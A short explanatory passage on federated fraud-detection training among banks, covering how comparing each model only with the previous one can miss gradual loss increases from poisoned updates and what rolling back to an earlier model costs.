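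A check that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If the loss rises by 5% in each of ten rounds, no single increase looks alarming, but the final loss is 63% higher than at the start. The server should also compare each new model with the best earlier one.

Rolling back also discards the honest banks' work. If the first false update arrived in round 60 of 80, the banks must return to the model from round 59 and lose 21 rounds of training, including anything the specialist bank taught the others about a new fraud. If they can't date the attack, they may have to restart training. Restoring the model also doesn't reverse decisions made using the poisoned one. The banks would have to score past payments again to find the fraudulent transfers it missed, and the money may be gone by then.
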